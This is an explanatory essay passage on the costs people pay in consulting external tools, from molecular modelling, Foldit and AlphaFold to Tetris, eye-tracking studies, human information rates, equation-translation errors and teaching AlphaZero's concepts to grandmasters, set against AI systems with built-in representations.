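Modelling software starts from a list of coordinates, with three numbers for each atom, so a protein of 3,000 atoms needs 9,000 numbers. The software can use these to draw every bond as a stick, or to replace the chain with a smooth ribbon that shows how it folds. It can also find the protein's surface by rolling an imaginary ball the size of a water molecule over the atoms and recording where the ball touches them. Pockets in this surface are places where a drug might fit.

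The software also estimates the molecule's energy, which tends to be lower for the shapes that the molecule actually takes. It usually does this with a force field, a formula that treats atoms as charged balls on springs. In simplified form, the energy is

*E* = Σ *k*(*r* − *r*₀)² + Σ *c*(*θ* − *θ*₀)² + Σ *T*(*φ*) + Σ [4*ε*((*σ*/*d*)¹² − (*σ*/*d*)⁶) + *Cq*₁*q*₂/*d*]

The first sum adds a penalty for each bond whose length *r* differs from its normal length *r*₀. The second does the same for the angles between bonds, and *T* is the penalty for twisting the molecule around a bond. The last sum covers pairs of atoms that are not directly bonded, where *d* is the distance between the atoms, *σ* sets their size, *ε* sets how strongly they attract each other at close range, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are their electric charges.

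Two uncharged atoms with *σ* = 3.4 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter) have their lowest energy, −*ε*, when they are about 3.8 ångströms apart. Pushing them to 3 ångströms apart raises the energy to about 9.5*ε*. A viewer can see this kind of collision because the balls overlap on the screen. But 3,000 atoms make about 4.5 million pairs, most of them too far apart to matter much individually, and nobody can add up their effects by looking, so the software has to calculate the total and show it as a number or a color.

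### What the picture leaves out

A real molecule consists of atomic nuclei held together by electrons, rather than balls and sticks. In an ordinary force field, the electrons appear only indirectly, in the strengths of the springs and the fixed charges on the balls. A spring in the formula above can stretch but never break, so this kind of model can't show a chemical reaction. *Elements and roadmap for interactive molecular graphics and modeling “in the Holodeck”*, a review from January 2026, says users can explore reactions interactively if the software uses approximate quantum mechanics or machine-learned energy formulas.

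Entropy is harder to draw. It depends on how many arrangements a molecule can take, while a picture shows one of them. Suppose a molecule has one compact shape and 100 looser ones, and each looser shape has 2 kilocalories per mole more energy. A shape's likelihood compared with the compact one is

e^(−*ΔE*/*RT*)

where *ΔE* is the difference in energy, *T* is the temperature and *R* is a constant. At room temperature, *RT* is about 0.6 kilocalories per mole, so each looser shape is only about 3% as likely as the compact one. Because there are 100 of them, though, the molecule spends about 77% of its time in one or other of the looser shapes. Someone who looked only at the picture with the lowest energy would get the wrong idea of the molecule.

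A protein's motion is also hard to display. Each possible shape of a protein with 3,000 atoms is a point in a space of 9,000 dimensions, and the energy is like the height of the ground at each point. To know how easily the protein can change from one shape to another, a chemist needs to find the lowest pass between two valleys. A film of the moving protein shows only one path, so the viewer can't tell whether there was an easier one. An AI might have a built-in representation that handled many more dimensions than human vision does, but nobody has a way to show it on a screen.

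### Foldit

Predicting how proteins fold shows both the power and the limits of vision in solving problems. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. If each link in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. In the 2000s, the biochemist David Baker's group used volunteers' home computers to search for low-energy shapes with a program called Rosetta, which displayed its progress as a screen saver. In the interview *Protein designer David Baker*, Baker says volunteers began writing in to complain that the program wasn't folding the proteins very well and that they could do better themselves.

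Baker and computer scientists turned the Rosetta program into an online game, Foldit. The game shows the protein on the screen and marks clashing atoms, empty spaces inside the fold, and water-avoiding parts that stick out when they should be on the inside. Players pull and twist the chain, and can run automatic routines to tidy up small details. Their score rises as the calculated energy falls. The players judge the overall shape by eye, while the program adds up the millions of pairs.

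In "Predicting protein structures with a multiplayer online game" (2010), Seth Cooper and his colleagues tested the players on ten puzzles using proteins whose structures weren't yet public. The best players' solutions were more accurate than those of Rosetta's automatic refinement in five puzzles and about as accurate in three. Players did especially well when a large part of the chain had to move to bury its water-avoiding parts. Such a move often raises the energy before lowering it, and a person who can see where it is leading may accept a lower score for a while.

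The players were using Rosetta's routines too, so this wasn't a contest between people and software. The comparison was also between the best of many players and a single program. But the result suggests that human vision could add something the program lacked at the time.

In 2011, Foldit players helped to find the structure of an enzyme from a monkey virus, which scientists had failed to do for more than ten years. Within about three weeks, the players produced a model accurate enough for crystallographers to work out the real structure from their X-ray data.

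In a later contest, according to *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* (2016), 469 Foldit players, two trained crystallographers, 61 undergraduates and two automatic programs each tried to build the structure of a yeast protein. The human competitors got the protein's sequence and a map of where its electrons were, made from X-ray data. A team of Foldit players built the most accurate structure, not counting the parts of the protein that had no fixed position. Practice may explain some of the differences, because more than half of the players had tried puzzles with such maps before, while the undergraduates had no experience.

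Electron microscope maps give people a visible shape to fit a protein chain into, a task they are good at. In a 2019 study, *Building de novo cryo-electron microscopy structures collaboratively with citizen scientists*, players couldn't get close to the right fold for one protein when they had only computer models to start from, but they found it once they had a map. Without the map, they had to rely on the energy score and their sense of what a protein should look like, which weren't enough in this case.

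### Handling molecules in virtual reality

A flat screen hides depth, which makes it harder to thread one part of a molecule behind another. In virtual reality, users can walk around a simulated molecule and take hold of its atoms. The software calculates the forces on every atom from a formula for the molecule's energy, adds the pull of the user's hand, moves the atoms a tiny distance and repeats this many times a second. If the user pulls in a direction that requires a lot of energy, the molecule resists or springs back. According to the January 2026 review, people can apparently sense the energy landscape by sight, without feeling any force in their hands.

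In *Sampling molecular conformations and dynamics in a multiuser virtual reality framework*, O'Connor, Deeks and colleagues (2018) compared how quickly people could manipulate simulated molecules in virtual reality and with a mouse or a touch screen. Participants had to thread a methane molecule through a tiny carbon tube, reverse the direction in which a spiral molecule winds, and tie a knot in a small protein. They finished faster in virtual reality, especially when the task involved movements in all three dimensions, as tying a knot does.

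The study measured how quickly people could carry out a change described to them. A chemist looking for an unknown route between two shapes would also have to work out what change to make, and the experiment doesn't show that virtual reality helps with that. Still, it found that working through a flat screen slowed people down and that better equipment reduced the delay. Poor interfaces may likewise account for part of the gap between tools and built-in modules.

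### Asking AlphaFold

Foldit players were competing with programs that searched for low energies. In 2020, Google's DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2, which had instead learned from known protein structures, in a regular blind test of structure prediction. Many of its predictions were about as accurate as experiments. Since 2022, anyone has been able to look up its predictions for more than 200 million proteins in a free database. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and with small molecules such as drugs. In 2025, researchers at MIT and the company Recursion released Boltz-2, an open model that also estimates how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein.

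A chemist in 2026 can get a protein structure in minutes that might once have taken years of laboratory work. She receives the atoms' coordinates and a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each part of the chain. She opens the file in the same kind of graphics software chemists have used for decades. The database colors the most reliable parts dark blue and the least reliable orange, so she can see at once which parts to doubt.

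For many purposes, a biologist needs only the protein structure that AlphaFold predicts. If she wants to know whether a pocket is large enough for a drug, she doesn't need to have been able to predict the pocket herself. Having AlphaFold's representation built into her own mind would save her only the minutes it takes to get a prediction, and she can avoid repeating that wait for every protein by writing a script that submits 1,000 at once.

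AlphaFold's output file doesn't explain why a protein folds as it does. A Foldit player who notices a water-avoiding patch on the outside of a fold has found a reason to change it, and can look for the same fault in the next protein. An AlphaFold user gets a much better structure but may learn less about folding. The specialized representation remains outside her mind, and she views its predictions with ordinary vision. She knows no more about the shape of a protein she hasn't submitted than she did before AlphaFold existed, except for what she has learned from looking at many predictions.

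AlphaFold's predictions also share some of the limits of older pictures. The program usually gives one static shape for a protein that may move among several. According to the database's guidance, it has not been validated for predicting the effects of mutations, which are often what a medical researcher wants to know. The ribbon diagram looks equally convincing whatever her question is, so she has to learn from other sources which questions she can use it to answer.

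Human vision is still useful for this work, even with AlphaFold. *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* reported in 2025 that Foldit players had improved structure models that scientists had already built from X-ray data. But vision no longer gives people the advantage it gave Cooper's players in 2010. Although software had turned folding into a visual problem and many thousands of people had practiced on it, within about ten years AlphaFold, using a learned representation, could predict most structures from their sequences far better than people could. The players can also use AlphaFold as a tool.

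## What it costs a person to consult an external representation

Access cost is the time and attention a person needs to reach an external representation and read or change it. It matters mainly in proportion to how often the person needs to consult the representation. A biologist who looks up one protein structure a week hardly cares whether it takes ten seconds or a minute, but a Tetris player has to place a new piece every few seconds, and half a second's delay may ruin the game. Psychologists have measured access costs down to fractions of a second and have found that slight changes affect what people look up as well as how fast they work.

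### When the screen is faster than the head

Using the outside world is sometimes quicker than thinking. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, measured the Tetris times that Clark and Chalmers later quoted. Turning a piece on the screen took about a third as long as imagining the turn. The estimate for imagined turns, 800 to 1,200 milliseconds, is rough. It comes from a pilot study in which three players judged whether two pieces shown side by side were the same shape or mirror images. Their times probably include recognizing the pieces and pressing an answer button, so the imagined turn itself may be quicker. But even if it took only half as long as estimated, turning the piece on the screen would still be faster.

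Players also turned pieces more often than they needed to. A piece with four orientations arrives in a random one, so placing it without wasted turns takes 1.5 turns on average. Kirsh and Maglio's players made more, and sometimes started before they could see the whole piece. In their version of the game, pieces entered from the top of the screen one row at a time, and a quick turn showed the hidden part 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Players turned pieces early more often when the visible part and its column still fit several shapes, though none reported noticing that shapes start in different columns.

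Kirsh and Maglio call such moves epistemic actions, physical actions people take mainly to make their thinking easier, faster or more reliable. Another example is moving a piece to the side wall and back before dropping it, apparently to count the columns. Players did this before only about 1% of drops, and mostly before long ones, when it is harder to judge by eye where the piece will land. Experts dropped pieces from about 16 rows up on average, but from about 20 rows up when they had checked against the wall. They made the extra moves when a mistake was most likely.

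Kirsh and Maglio thought that skilled players make particularly good use of the screen. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, found the opposite when they recorded 173 games by 59 players, most of them at tournaments held at a fan convention. The best players rarely made wasted turns or sideways moves. One player, who scored over a million points in a game of 1,281 pieces, turned only one piece further than any placement could require and only five pieces both clockwise and counterclockwise.

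The two studies' results differ less than they seem to. Destefano and colleagues used a version of Tetris that shows each piece whole from the start, so players had no reason to turn pieces early to identify them. They found that players with over 100,000 points moved pieces to the wall and back in at most 2% of cases, which is compatible with Kirsh and Maglio's 1%. By their looser measures, extra moves became more common as beginners improved and then declined, although these measures also count slips and changes of mind. Destefano and colleagues estimate that even after 20 hours of practice, players in the earlier experiments were near the lower end of the range of skill in their own study.

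If this is right, people use the screen while it is faster than their own minds and stop when practice has made their minds faster. Expert Tetris players, like mental abacus users, have internalized an external representation. But Tetris has only seven shapes, with 19 distinct orientations in total, and a player sees each one thousands of times. A chemist will never see most proteins, so she can't expect practice to replace her software.

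### Small delays change what people look up

In 1995, the computer scientist Dana Ballard and his colleagues published a study that tracked people's eyes as they copied a pattern of eight colored blocks on a computer screen. The pattern, the supply of blocks, and the space for the copy were in separate areas of the screen. Participants usually looked at the pattern twice for each block, once before picking the block up and again before putting it down. They seem to have looked first for the color and then for the position, remembering almost nothing in between. People can easily remember several blocks at once, so they could have looked at the pattern only two or three times in total and worked from memory.

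Ballard's group then moved the pattern 70 degrees away from the copy, so that participants had to turn their heads to see it. Turning the head takes less than a second longer than moving the eyes, but that was enough to make participants look less often and remember more.

The psychologists Wayne Gray and Wai-Tat Fu tested how changes in the effort of looking something up affect accuracy. In experiments published in 2004, people programmed a simulated video recorder with details of television shows, such as the channel and start time. Some could see the details on the screen throughout. Others had to move the mouse to a gray box and click it to see the detail underneath. A third group had the same boxes but first memorized the details, which made recalling them much quicker.

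Participants could always check the correct details with a glance or a click, but they often relied on memory, even when remembering was only slightly quicker than looking and even though it led to more mistakes. Gray and Fu concluded that "milliseconds matter". They argue that people unconsciously choose whichever small sequence of actions takes the least effort, with no special preference for memory or the screen. They call these influences soft constraints because they make some ways of doing a task more likely without ruling out the others.

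In 2006, Gray and other colleagues ran another block-copying study, in which a window covered the pattern. To see the pattern, some participants held down a key, others moved the mouse to the window, and others had to move the mouse and then wait one second. When the pattern took longer to uncover, people uncovered it less often, studied it for longer each time, and placed more blocks from memory.

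Making a representation harder to consult can also help. In a 2009 study, Phillip Morgan and his colleagues interrupted people during a similar task. Those who had to move the mouse and wait 2.5 seconds to see the pattern remembered more of it after the interruption than those who could always see it, because they had been relying more on memory. Someone who can look up everything instantly may learn less, which is a disadvantage if the tool later becomes unavailable.

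These were simple tasks in which participants could rely on memory instead of the screen. A chemist can't recall the energy of a molecule that nobody has calculated, so if she decides not to run her software, she has to guess or drop the question. She therefore has a better reason than Gray and Fu's participants to accept the delay, and she loses more if she doesn't.

### Bostrom on brain implants

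Connecting tools directly to the brain might save the time people lose in reaching for them, but Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that healthy people would gain little from it. Surgery carries risks such as infection and bleeding, and he cites a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal memory and selective attention. A healthy person would want a large benefit to justify these risks, but could get most of what an implant offers more safely and cheaply from a computer outside the body.

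According to Bostrom, the retina already sends nearly 10 million bits a second to the brain, where the visual cortex interprets them. The New York Times (2024) puts a high-definition video stream at about 5 million bits a second, roughly half that rate. Bostrom thinks a faster connection to the brain would do little for thinking and learning unless the rest of the brain could process the extra data. Upgrading all of that would amount to building an artificial general intelligence, which wouldn't need to be inside a person's head.

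A screen is already a fast way to get data into the brain, which supports people who think tools are enough. A chemist who sees a protein on a screen receives far more data than she can use, and a cable into her brain would only deliver more.

Bostrom's argument against implants also supports the case for built-in representations. People can use the retina's data because a large part of the brain specializes in processing it, but they have no such machinery for program code. A programmer with a cable into her brain would still need something like Yudkowsky's codic cortex to interpret what came through it. The argument is therefore consistent with Bostrom's claim that an AI with specialized machinery would have a big advantage.

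The case for tools is stronger if software can interpret the data before a person sees them. A program that checks code for errors can read a million lines and display one warning. If the programmer only has to understand the warning, she doesn't need a built-in module to process the million lines, but she misses anything the program wasn't written to find.

Bostrom's figure also covers only the information a person takes in. To ask a question, a person has to type, point or speak, all of which are much slower than seeing.

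### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people process about 10 bits a second, whether perceiving, acting or thinking. They based this figure on how many different things a person could do in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task.

A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. If every character were an unpredictable choice among 26 letters, this would be about 47 bits a second. But English is so predictable that each character adds only about 1 bit on average, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. Meister explained this rate to The Transmitter by saying that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and it takes ten yes-or-no questions to pick out one of them.

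Finger speed doesn't seem to be the limit. In blindfolded Rubik's cube contests, competitors study the cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. In one record attempt, the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second for looking and remembering alone. A shuffled pack of cards takes 226 bits to specify, and a memory champion studied one for 12.74 seconds, or about 17.7 bits a second.

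| Activity | Bits a second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing a string of ones and zeros | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfold | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorizing a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognizing objects | 30–50 |

The highest of these rates is ten times the lowest, so 10 bits a second is a rough estimate, not a precise limit. But it is tiny compared with the 1.6 billion bits a second that Zheng and Meister estimate for the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye. The retina compresses this signal before it reaches the optic nerve, so they put the nerve's output lower, at up to 100 million bits a second, which is ten times Bostrom's figure. Either way, nearly all the data that enter the eye have no effect on what the person does.

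Zheng and Meister answer several objections. Nobody with a photographic memory has won the memory contests, though some people claim to have one. People also can't read a word a few centimeters to the side of the one they are looking at without moving their eyes, even though they feel that they see a whole scene in detail. That feeling comes largely from knowing that they can look anywhere.

Other scientists object to what the estimate leaves out. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants and so has an interest in the matter, attempts a calculation. It takes 14 groups of joints, gives each one ten possible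 positions, and updates them ten times a second. Since it takes 3.32 bits to pick one of ten positions, describing a person's posture takes

14 × 3.32 × 10 ≈ 465 bits a second.

This calculation assumes that every joint moves unpredictably, which is like assuming that all 26 letters are equally likely for the typist. Someone walking down a corridor repeats nearly the same movements at every step, so the true figure is lower, perhaps much lower. Sauerbrei's objection is better, because a person crossing rough ground makes many small corrections without thinking about them. The objection matters less for tools such as modelling software, since people usually decide consciously what to ask, but it helps explain why good displays work. A pilot who sees a needle near a speed bug uses fast visual processing that runs before any conscious choice. Only the conclusion that it is time to extend the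 flaps has to pass through the slow part.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that higher-level choices change slowly but adds that measurements of behavior can't rule out a faster stream of plans inside the brain. The speed of any such stream is unknown. Jiang also explains how a few bits can have large effects. Someone turning one face of a Rubik's cube makes a single choice, and trained movements, touch and the cube's mechanism carry it out. Similarly, a short remark can convey a lot to a friend who already knows the background, and a short command to a well-designed program can do a lot because the programmers have already supplied most of the details.

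### What a direct connection could change

If the limit is in thought, a direct connection to the brain can't remove it. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could bypass it. Jiang is more optimistic about moderate gains. An interface could save people the effort of moving, correct errors and predict what they want to say. Some recent systems already decode attempted speech at high rates. But more electrodes also pick up words that a person considered and rejected, so the user still has to choose which words to send. Jiang expects this choice to become the limit as the hardware improves.

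Some current brain-computer interfaces are much slower than hands. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports that people selecting targets on a screen managed about 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second with a mouse and 0.3 to 0.5 with Brainfingers, which takes its signals from sensors on the head. These results are weak evidence about the best implants, which record directly from the brain, but for now a mouse is the better choice for a healthy person.

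A limit on conscious thought would affect a built-in module too. An inborn codic cortex might examine a whole program at once, but it could still pass only a few tens of bits a second to conscious thought, as vision does. The person would benefit because the right bits would arrive without a request. Good software can also select the right bits. If a program has a million lines of 40 characters, and each character adds about 1 bit, as in English, reading it at 40 bits a second would take about 278 hours, or seven working weeks. Reading a 100-character warning from such software takes two or three seconds.

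The limit of 10 bits a second applies to people, and there is no reason to expect an AI's thinking to share it. An AI might be able to use a module's output in full detail when a human mind could only summarize it. That would give the AI an advantage over people with tools, but the advantage would come as much from its faster thinking as from the module.

### How much slower a person becomes

A simple calculation shows how access cost affects the speed of a whole piece of work. The numbers here are made up for illustration, and nobody has measured them. A person with a tool and an AI with the equivalent module work on the same problem, think equally fast, and take the same steps. The tool and the module give their answers almost instantly. Let

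- *t* be the number of seconds that one step of thought takes;
- *r* be the average number of consultations per step;
- *a* be the seconds of access per consultation;
- *c* be the seconds spent translating the question and the answer.

The AI needs *t* seconds for each step, while the person needs *t* + *r*(*a* + *c*). The AI is therefore faster by a factor of

1 + *r*(*a* + *c*)/*t*.

With 20 seconds of access and translation per consultation and 2 seconds per step of thought, the results are:

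| How often the person consults the tool | *r* | Person's time per step | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 steps | 0.01 | 2.2 seconds | 1.1 times |
| Once in 5 steps | 0.2 | 6 seconds | 3 times |
| At every step | 1 | 22 seconds | 11 times |

With the same tool and the same delay, the AI's advantage can be negligible or very large. An engineer who checks a finished bridge design is near the top of the table, while someone who needs to test every thought against a simulation is at the bottom. People who disagree about built-in representations may have different kinds of work in mind.

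Buying a faster tool doesn't help in this example, because the person isn't waiting for the tool. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the corresponding point about computers in 1967. Amdahl's law, which Sotala cites, has the same form as the formula for researchers who think 1,000 times faster, with *n* processors in place of the 1,000. If a fraction *f* of a program's work can be divided among the processors, the program runs at most 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast, however many processors there are, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. Likewise, if the tool's running time is a fraction *f* of the person's working time, a faster tool lets the person work at most 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast.

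Suppose the tool and the module each take 5 seconds to compute an answer, and both the person and the AI need an answer once in five steps. The person then takes 2 + 0.2 × 25 = 7 seconds per step and the AI takes 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 3. If a new chip makes the computation instant for both, the person's time falls to 6 seconds and the AI's to 2. That makes the person 17% faster and the AI 50% faster, so the AI goes from 2.3 times the person's speed to 3 times. Faster computers can therefore widen the gap even when both sides have them.

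However, Sotala mentions a 1988 reply to Amdahl in which John Gustafson observed that users with more processors tend to solve larger problems instead of solving the same problem sooner. A chemist who used to test one molecule at a time can submit 1,000 in one request if the computer can handle them. This reduces *r*, as long as she can specify the 1,000 molecules in advance.

A better interface would reduce *a* and *c*. Choosing one question out of a million takes 20 bits, or 2 seconds at 10 bits a second, and an answer of the same size might take another 2 seconds. Most of the 20 seconds in the example would then be spent on tasks such as switching programs, finding the right menu and remembering what one was doing. If designers could reduce the total to 4 seconds, the AI's advantage with one consultation every five steps would fall from 3 times to 1.4 times.

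### The questions people never ask

The formula treats *r* as fixed, but the block-copying experiments show that people consult a source less often when doing so takes more time or effort. Someone who gives up on a slow tool will have a low *r* and seem to lose hardly any time. But she will miss mistakes and leave ideas untried, and these losses don't appear in a record of how long she worked.

Suppose a programmer could save an hour by finding a shortcut, and checking each possible shortcut takes her 20 seconds. A check is worth making only if it has at least a 1 in 180 chance of succeeding. For an AI that takes a tenth of a second per check, a 1 in 36,000 chance is enough. If there are 1,000 possible shortcuts, each with a 1 in 500 chance of working, the programmer would need more than five hours to check them all, so she sensibly checks none. The AI can check them all in 100 seconds and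 has about an 86% chance of finding at least one that works.

In this case, the programmer never does the work at all, so it would be misleading to say that the tool only makes her slower. She could write a script to check all 1,000, but she would have to think of it and be able to list the possibilities. The imagined Kasparov with search built into his perception would have the same advantage over a player with a chess program.

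People may also give up too early. Gray and Fu's participants skipped checks that took a click and would have prevented errors. If programmers do the same, the real loss is larger than calculated, although people may take more care when mistakes have serious consequences.

### Measuring it in real work

To find *r* in real work, researchers could record the screens and eye movements of programmers, chemists and engineers for several weeks. They would count each time somebody turned to a tool and measure how long it took to return to the problem. It is hard to say where one step of thought ends and the next begins, but the formula doesn't require this. If *s* is the share of working time that goes on access and translation, the AI's advantage is

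1/(1 − *s*).

People would spend 67% of their time this way if the advantage were threefold, and 91% if it were elevenfold. A researcher could check these shares without knowing what anyone was thinking, except when a person looking at a screen might be either reading the result or already thinking about it.

This would measure only the consultations people already make. To find the ones they avoid, researchers would have to make consulting easier or harder, as Gray and his colleagues did, but with difficult work and experienced users. On some days they could randomly add 1, 5 or 20 seconds to each request, and on others they could show results beside the work before anyone asked. The problems would need to be of known difficulty so that the researchers could compare the quality of participants' solutions as well as their speed.

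If *r* stayed nearly the same, people were already asking most of the questions they needed to ask, and the formula would give a fair estimate of what they lose. If *r* rose sharply as the effort of looking approached zero and people found better solutions, that effort had been keeping them from useful ideas. The experiment would have to last months, since people might ask many idle questions while the display was new, or learn to do without the tool, as the best Tetris players seem to have done.

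## What it costs to translate problems into a tool and results back

People often make mistakes when they translate a problem into a tool or translate the result back. The speed calculation in the previous section allowed a few seconds for each translation but assumed no mistakes. If someone enters a problem incorrectly, the tool correctly solves a different problem, and if they misread a correct result, they may do worse than they would have without the tool.

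### Six students for every professor

In a study published in 1981, John Clement, Jack Lochhead and George Monk asked engineering students to write an equation for "There are six times as many students as professors at this university", using *S* for the number of students and *P* for the number of professors. The right answer is *S* = 6*P*. According to Thomas (1994), 37% of the students got it wrong, and two-thirds of those wrote 6*S* = *P*, which would mean there were six times as many professors as students.

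Reversing the equation makes any answer calculated from it wrong. At a university with 3,000 students and six students for every professor, the right equation gives 500 professors and the reversed one gives 18,000. A better calculator wouldn't help, because a calculator multiplies 3,000 by 6 as reliably as it divides 3,000 by 6.

One explanation is that students copy the word order, in which six comes first, then students, then professors. Clement (1982) thought that some students picture six students beside one professor and write that down, so that 6*S* means "six students" and the equals sign means that they go with one professor. Lopez-Real (1995) mentions that people also reverse sentences such as "*y* is 8 times *z*". Copying the word order would give the right equation there, so copying can't be the only cause. People may attach the 8 to whichever quantity is larger.

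The six studies in *Determining the Sources of Error in a Translation from Sentence to Equation* (1983) traced the mistake mainly to haste, not thinking to check, and writing the equation without returning to the sentence's meaning. Checking is easy. If there are 10 professors, there should be 60 students, so the correct equation (S = 6P) gives 60 = 60, while the reversed one (6S = P) gives 360 = 10. Any engineering student can do this arithmetic, but the reversed equation doesn't look wrong enough to prompt a check. *The Students–Professors Problem* later found the same error among Danish upper secondary students.

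Wording can make a problem much harder even when the mathematics is trivial. In one problem, gas costs $1.13 a gallon at an ARCO station, which is 5 cents less than at Chevron, and the question is how much 5 gallons cost at Chevron. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Problems with word problems*, college students are 16 times more likely to get this wrong than when Chevron's gas is described as costing 5 cents more. The word "less" tempts them to subtract, which gives $5.40 instead of $5.90.

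The form of input a tool requires also affects how often people make translation errors. Soloway, Lochhead and Clement reported in 1982 that students made fewer reversal errors when they wrote a short computer program instead of an equation. A program has to compute the number of students from the number of professors, so it is harder to write one as a mere picture of the situation. Designers can therefore prevent some translation errors by choosing the right form of input.

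People can now also have a language model turn the sentence into an equation, which removes most of the work for school problems like these. For a harder problem, the user still has to check that the equation matches what she meant, which requires much of the understanding she would have needed to write it herself. An AI with a built-in algebra module would avoid this work only when a question came up in its own reasoning already in the form the module uses.

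### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Errors in interpreting a tool's results can be just as serious. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that the language model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. As The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains, GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. This was a useful literature search, but its users misunderstood the results. The website where the problems were listed as "open" used that label only to mean that its owner, Thomas Bloom, didn't know of a solution.

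In that case, the solutions were at least in a language that mathematicians read. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, doesn't express its knowledge in words. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions, with a search through possible moves. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in the network, although the program had not trained on human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not have and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

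They started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that it had considered. At every move, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, 16,384 of them in one of the layers they used. The researchers looked for a second list, *v*, such that

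*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every move, where *z*⁺ is the network's list for the preferred line and *z*⁻ its list for a worse one. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. For example, if the lists were only three numbers long, with *z*⁺ = (5, 2, 1) and *z*⁻ = (3, 2, 4), then *v* = (1, 0, 0) would work, because it gives 5 for the good line and 3 for the bad one. The method favors a *v* with few numbers other than zero, so that it represents a single idea as far as possible. Each *v* is a candidate concept.

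Most candidate concepts were of no use for teaching, so the researchers filtered them in two stages. First, they tested whether another AI could learn the concept. They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the finished program's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. Second, they tested for novelty by comparing AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild its *v* more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in the grandmasters' games.

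Choosing the student eliminated 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty test eliminated 27.1% of those that remained. Out of 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would remain after both steps.

The figure of 97.6% comes from the step of choosing a student and doesn't count concepts that a student tried and failed to learn, so some of the other 98% may still be learnable. Because of this filter, the grandmasters saw only concepts that an AI had learned from examples, so the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people can't learn. The method would also miss an idea that no single *v* could represent. A concept that passes the filter may still be too hard for people, because the student was an earlier version of the same network, while a grandmaster has a very different mind.

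Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
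| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players went from 25% correct to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the group was so small, and say the first puzzles may simply have prompted the players to look for strange moves. The study had no comparison group that studied equally strange puzzles based on other concepts, which could have tested this.

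The concepts were subtle. In a puzzle for one of them, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which tempted Black to push a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the defenses around Black's king so much that White could later sacrifice the queen for a bishop and a knight. The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four puzzles for this concept, but later found two in four new ones.

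The preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), also describes a failure. The concept was to gain space while behind in material, which means having pieces worth less in total than the opponent's. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected it in a later one, because Black seemed able to keep the extra material. The researchers suggest that people learn rules such as protecting the king early and valuing their pieces, while AlphaZero reassesses the importance of these things in each position. If so, learning from AlphaZero partly means unlearning habits that work well against other people.

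A chess program can give anyone a good move in a second. The grandmasters learned something they could use without the program, which is closer to what Yudkowsky imagined for Kasparov. But passing on parts of a few concepts took a team of researchers, a new mathematical method and hours of study by some of the world's strongest players.

### When people make the answers worse

People often use a tool's output as advice and decide for themselves, without trying to learn from the tool. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and the two did together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and gave 370 comparisons.

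On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). People did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.64), but in many of the tasks the AI alone would have done even better.

The result depended mainly on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and where the AI was better, adding people made performance worse (*g* = −0.54). As MIT Sloan reports, combinations also did better at creating content than at making decisions, although few of the experiments involved creating content.

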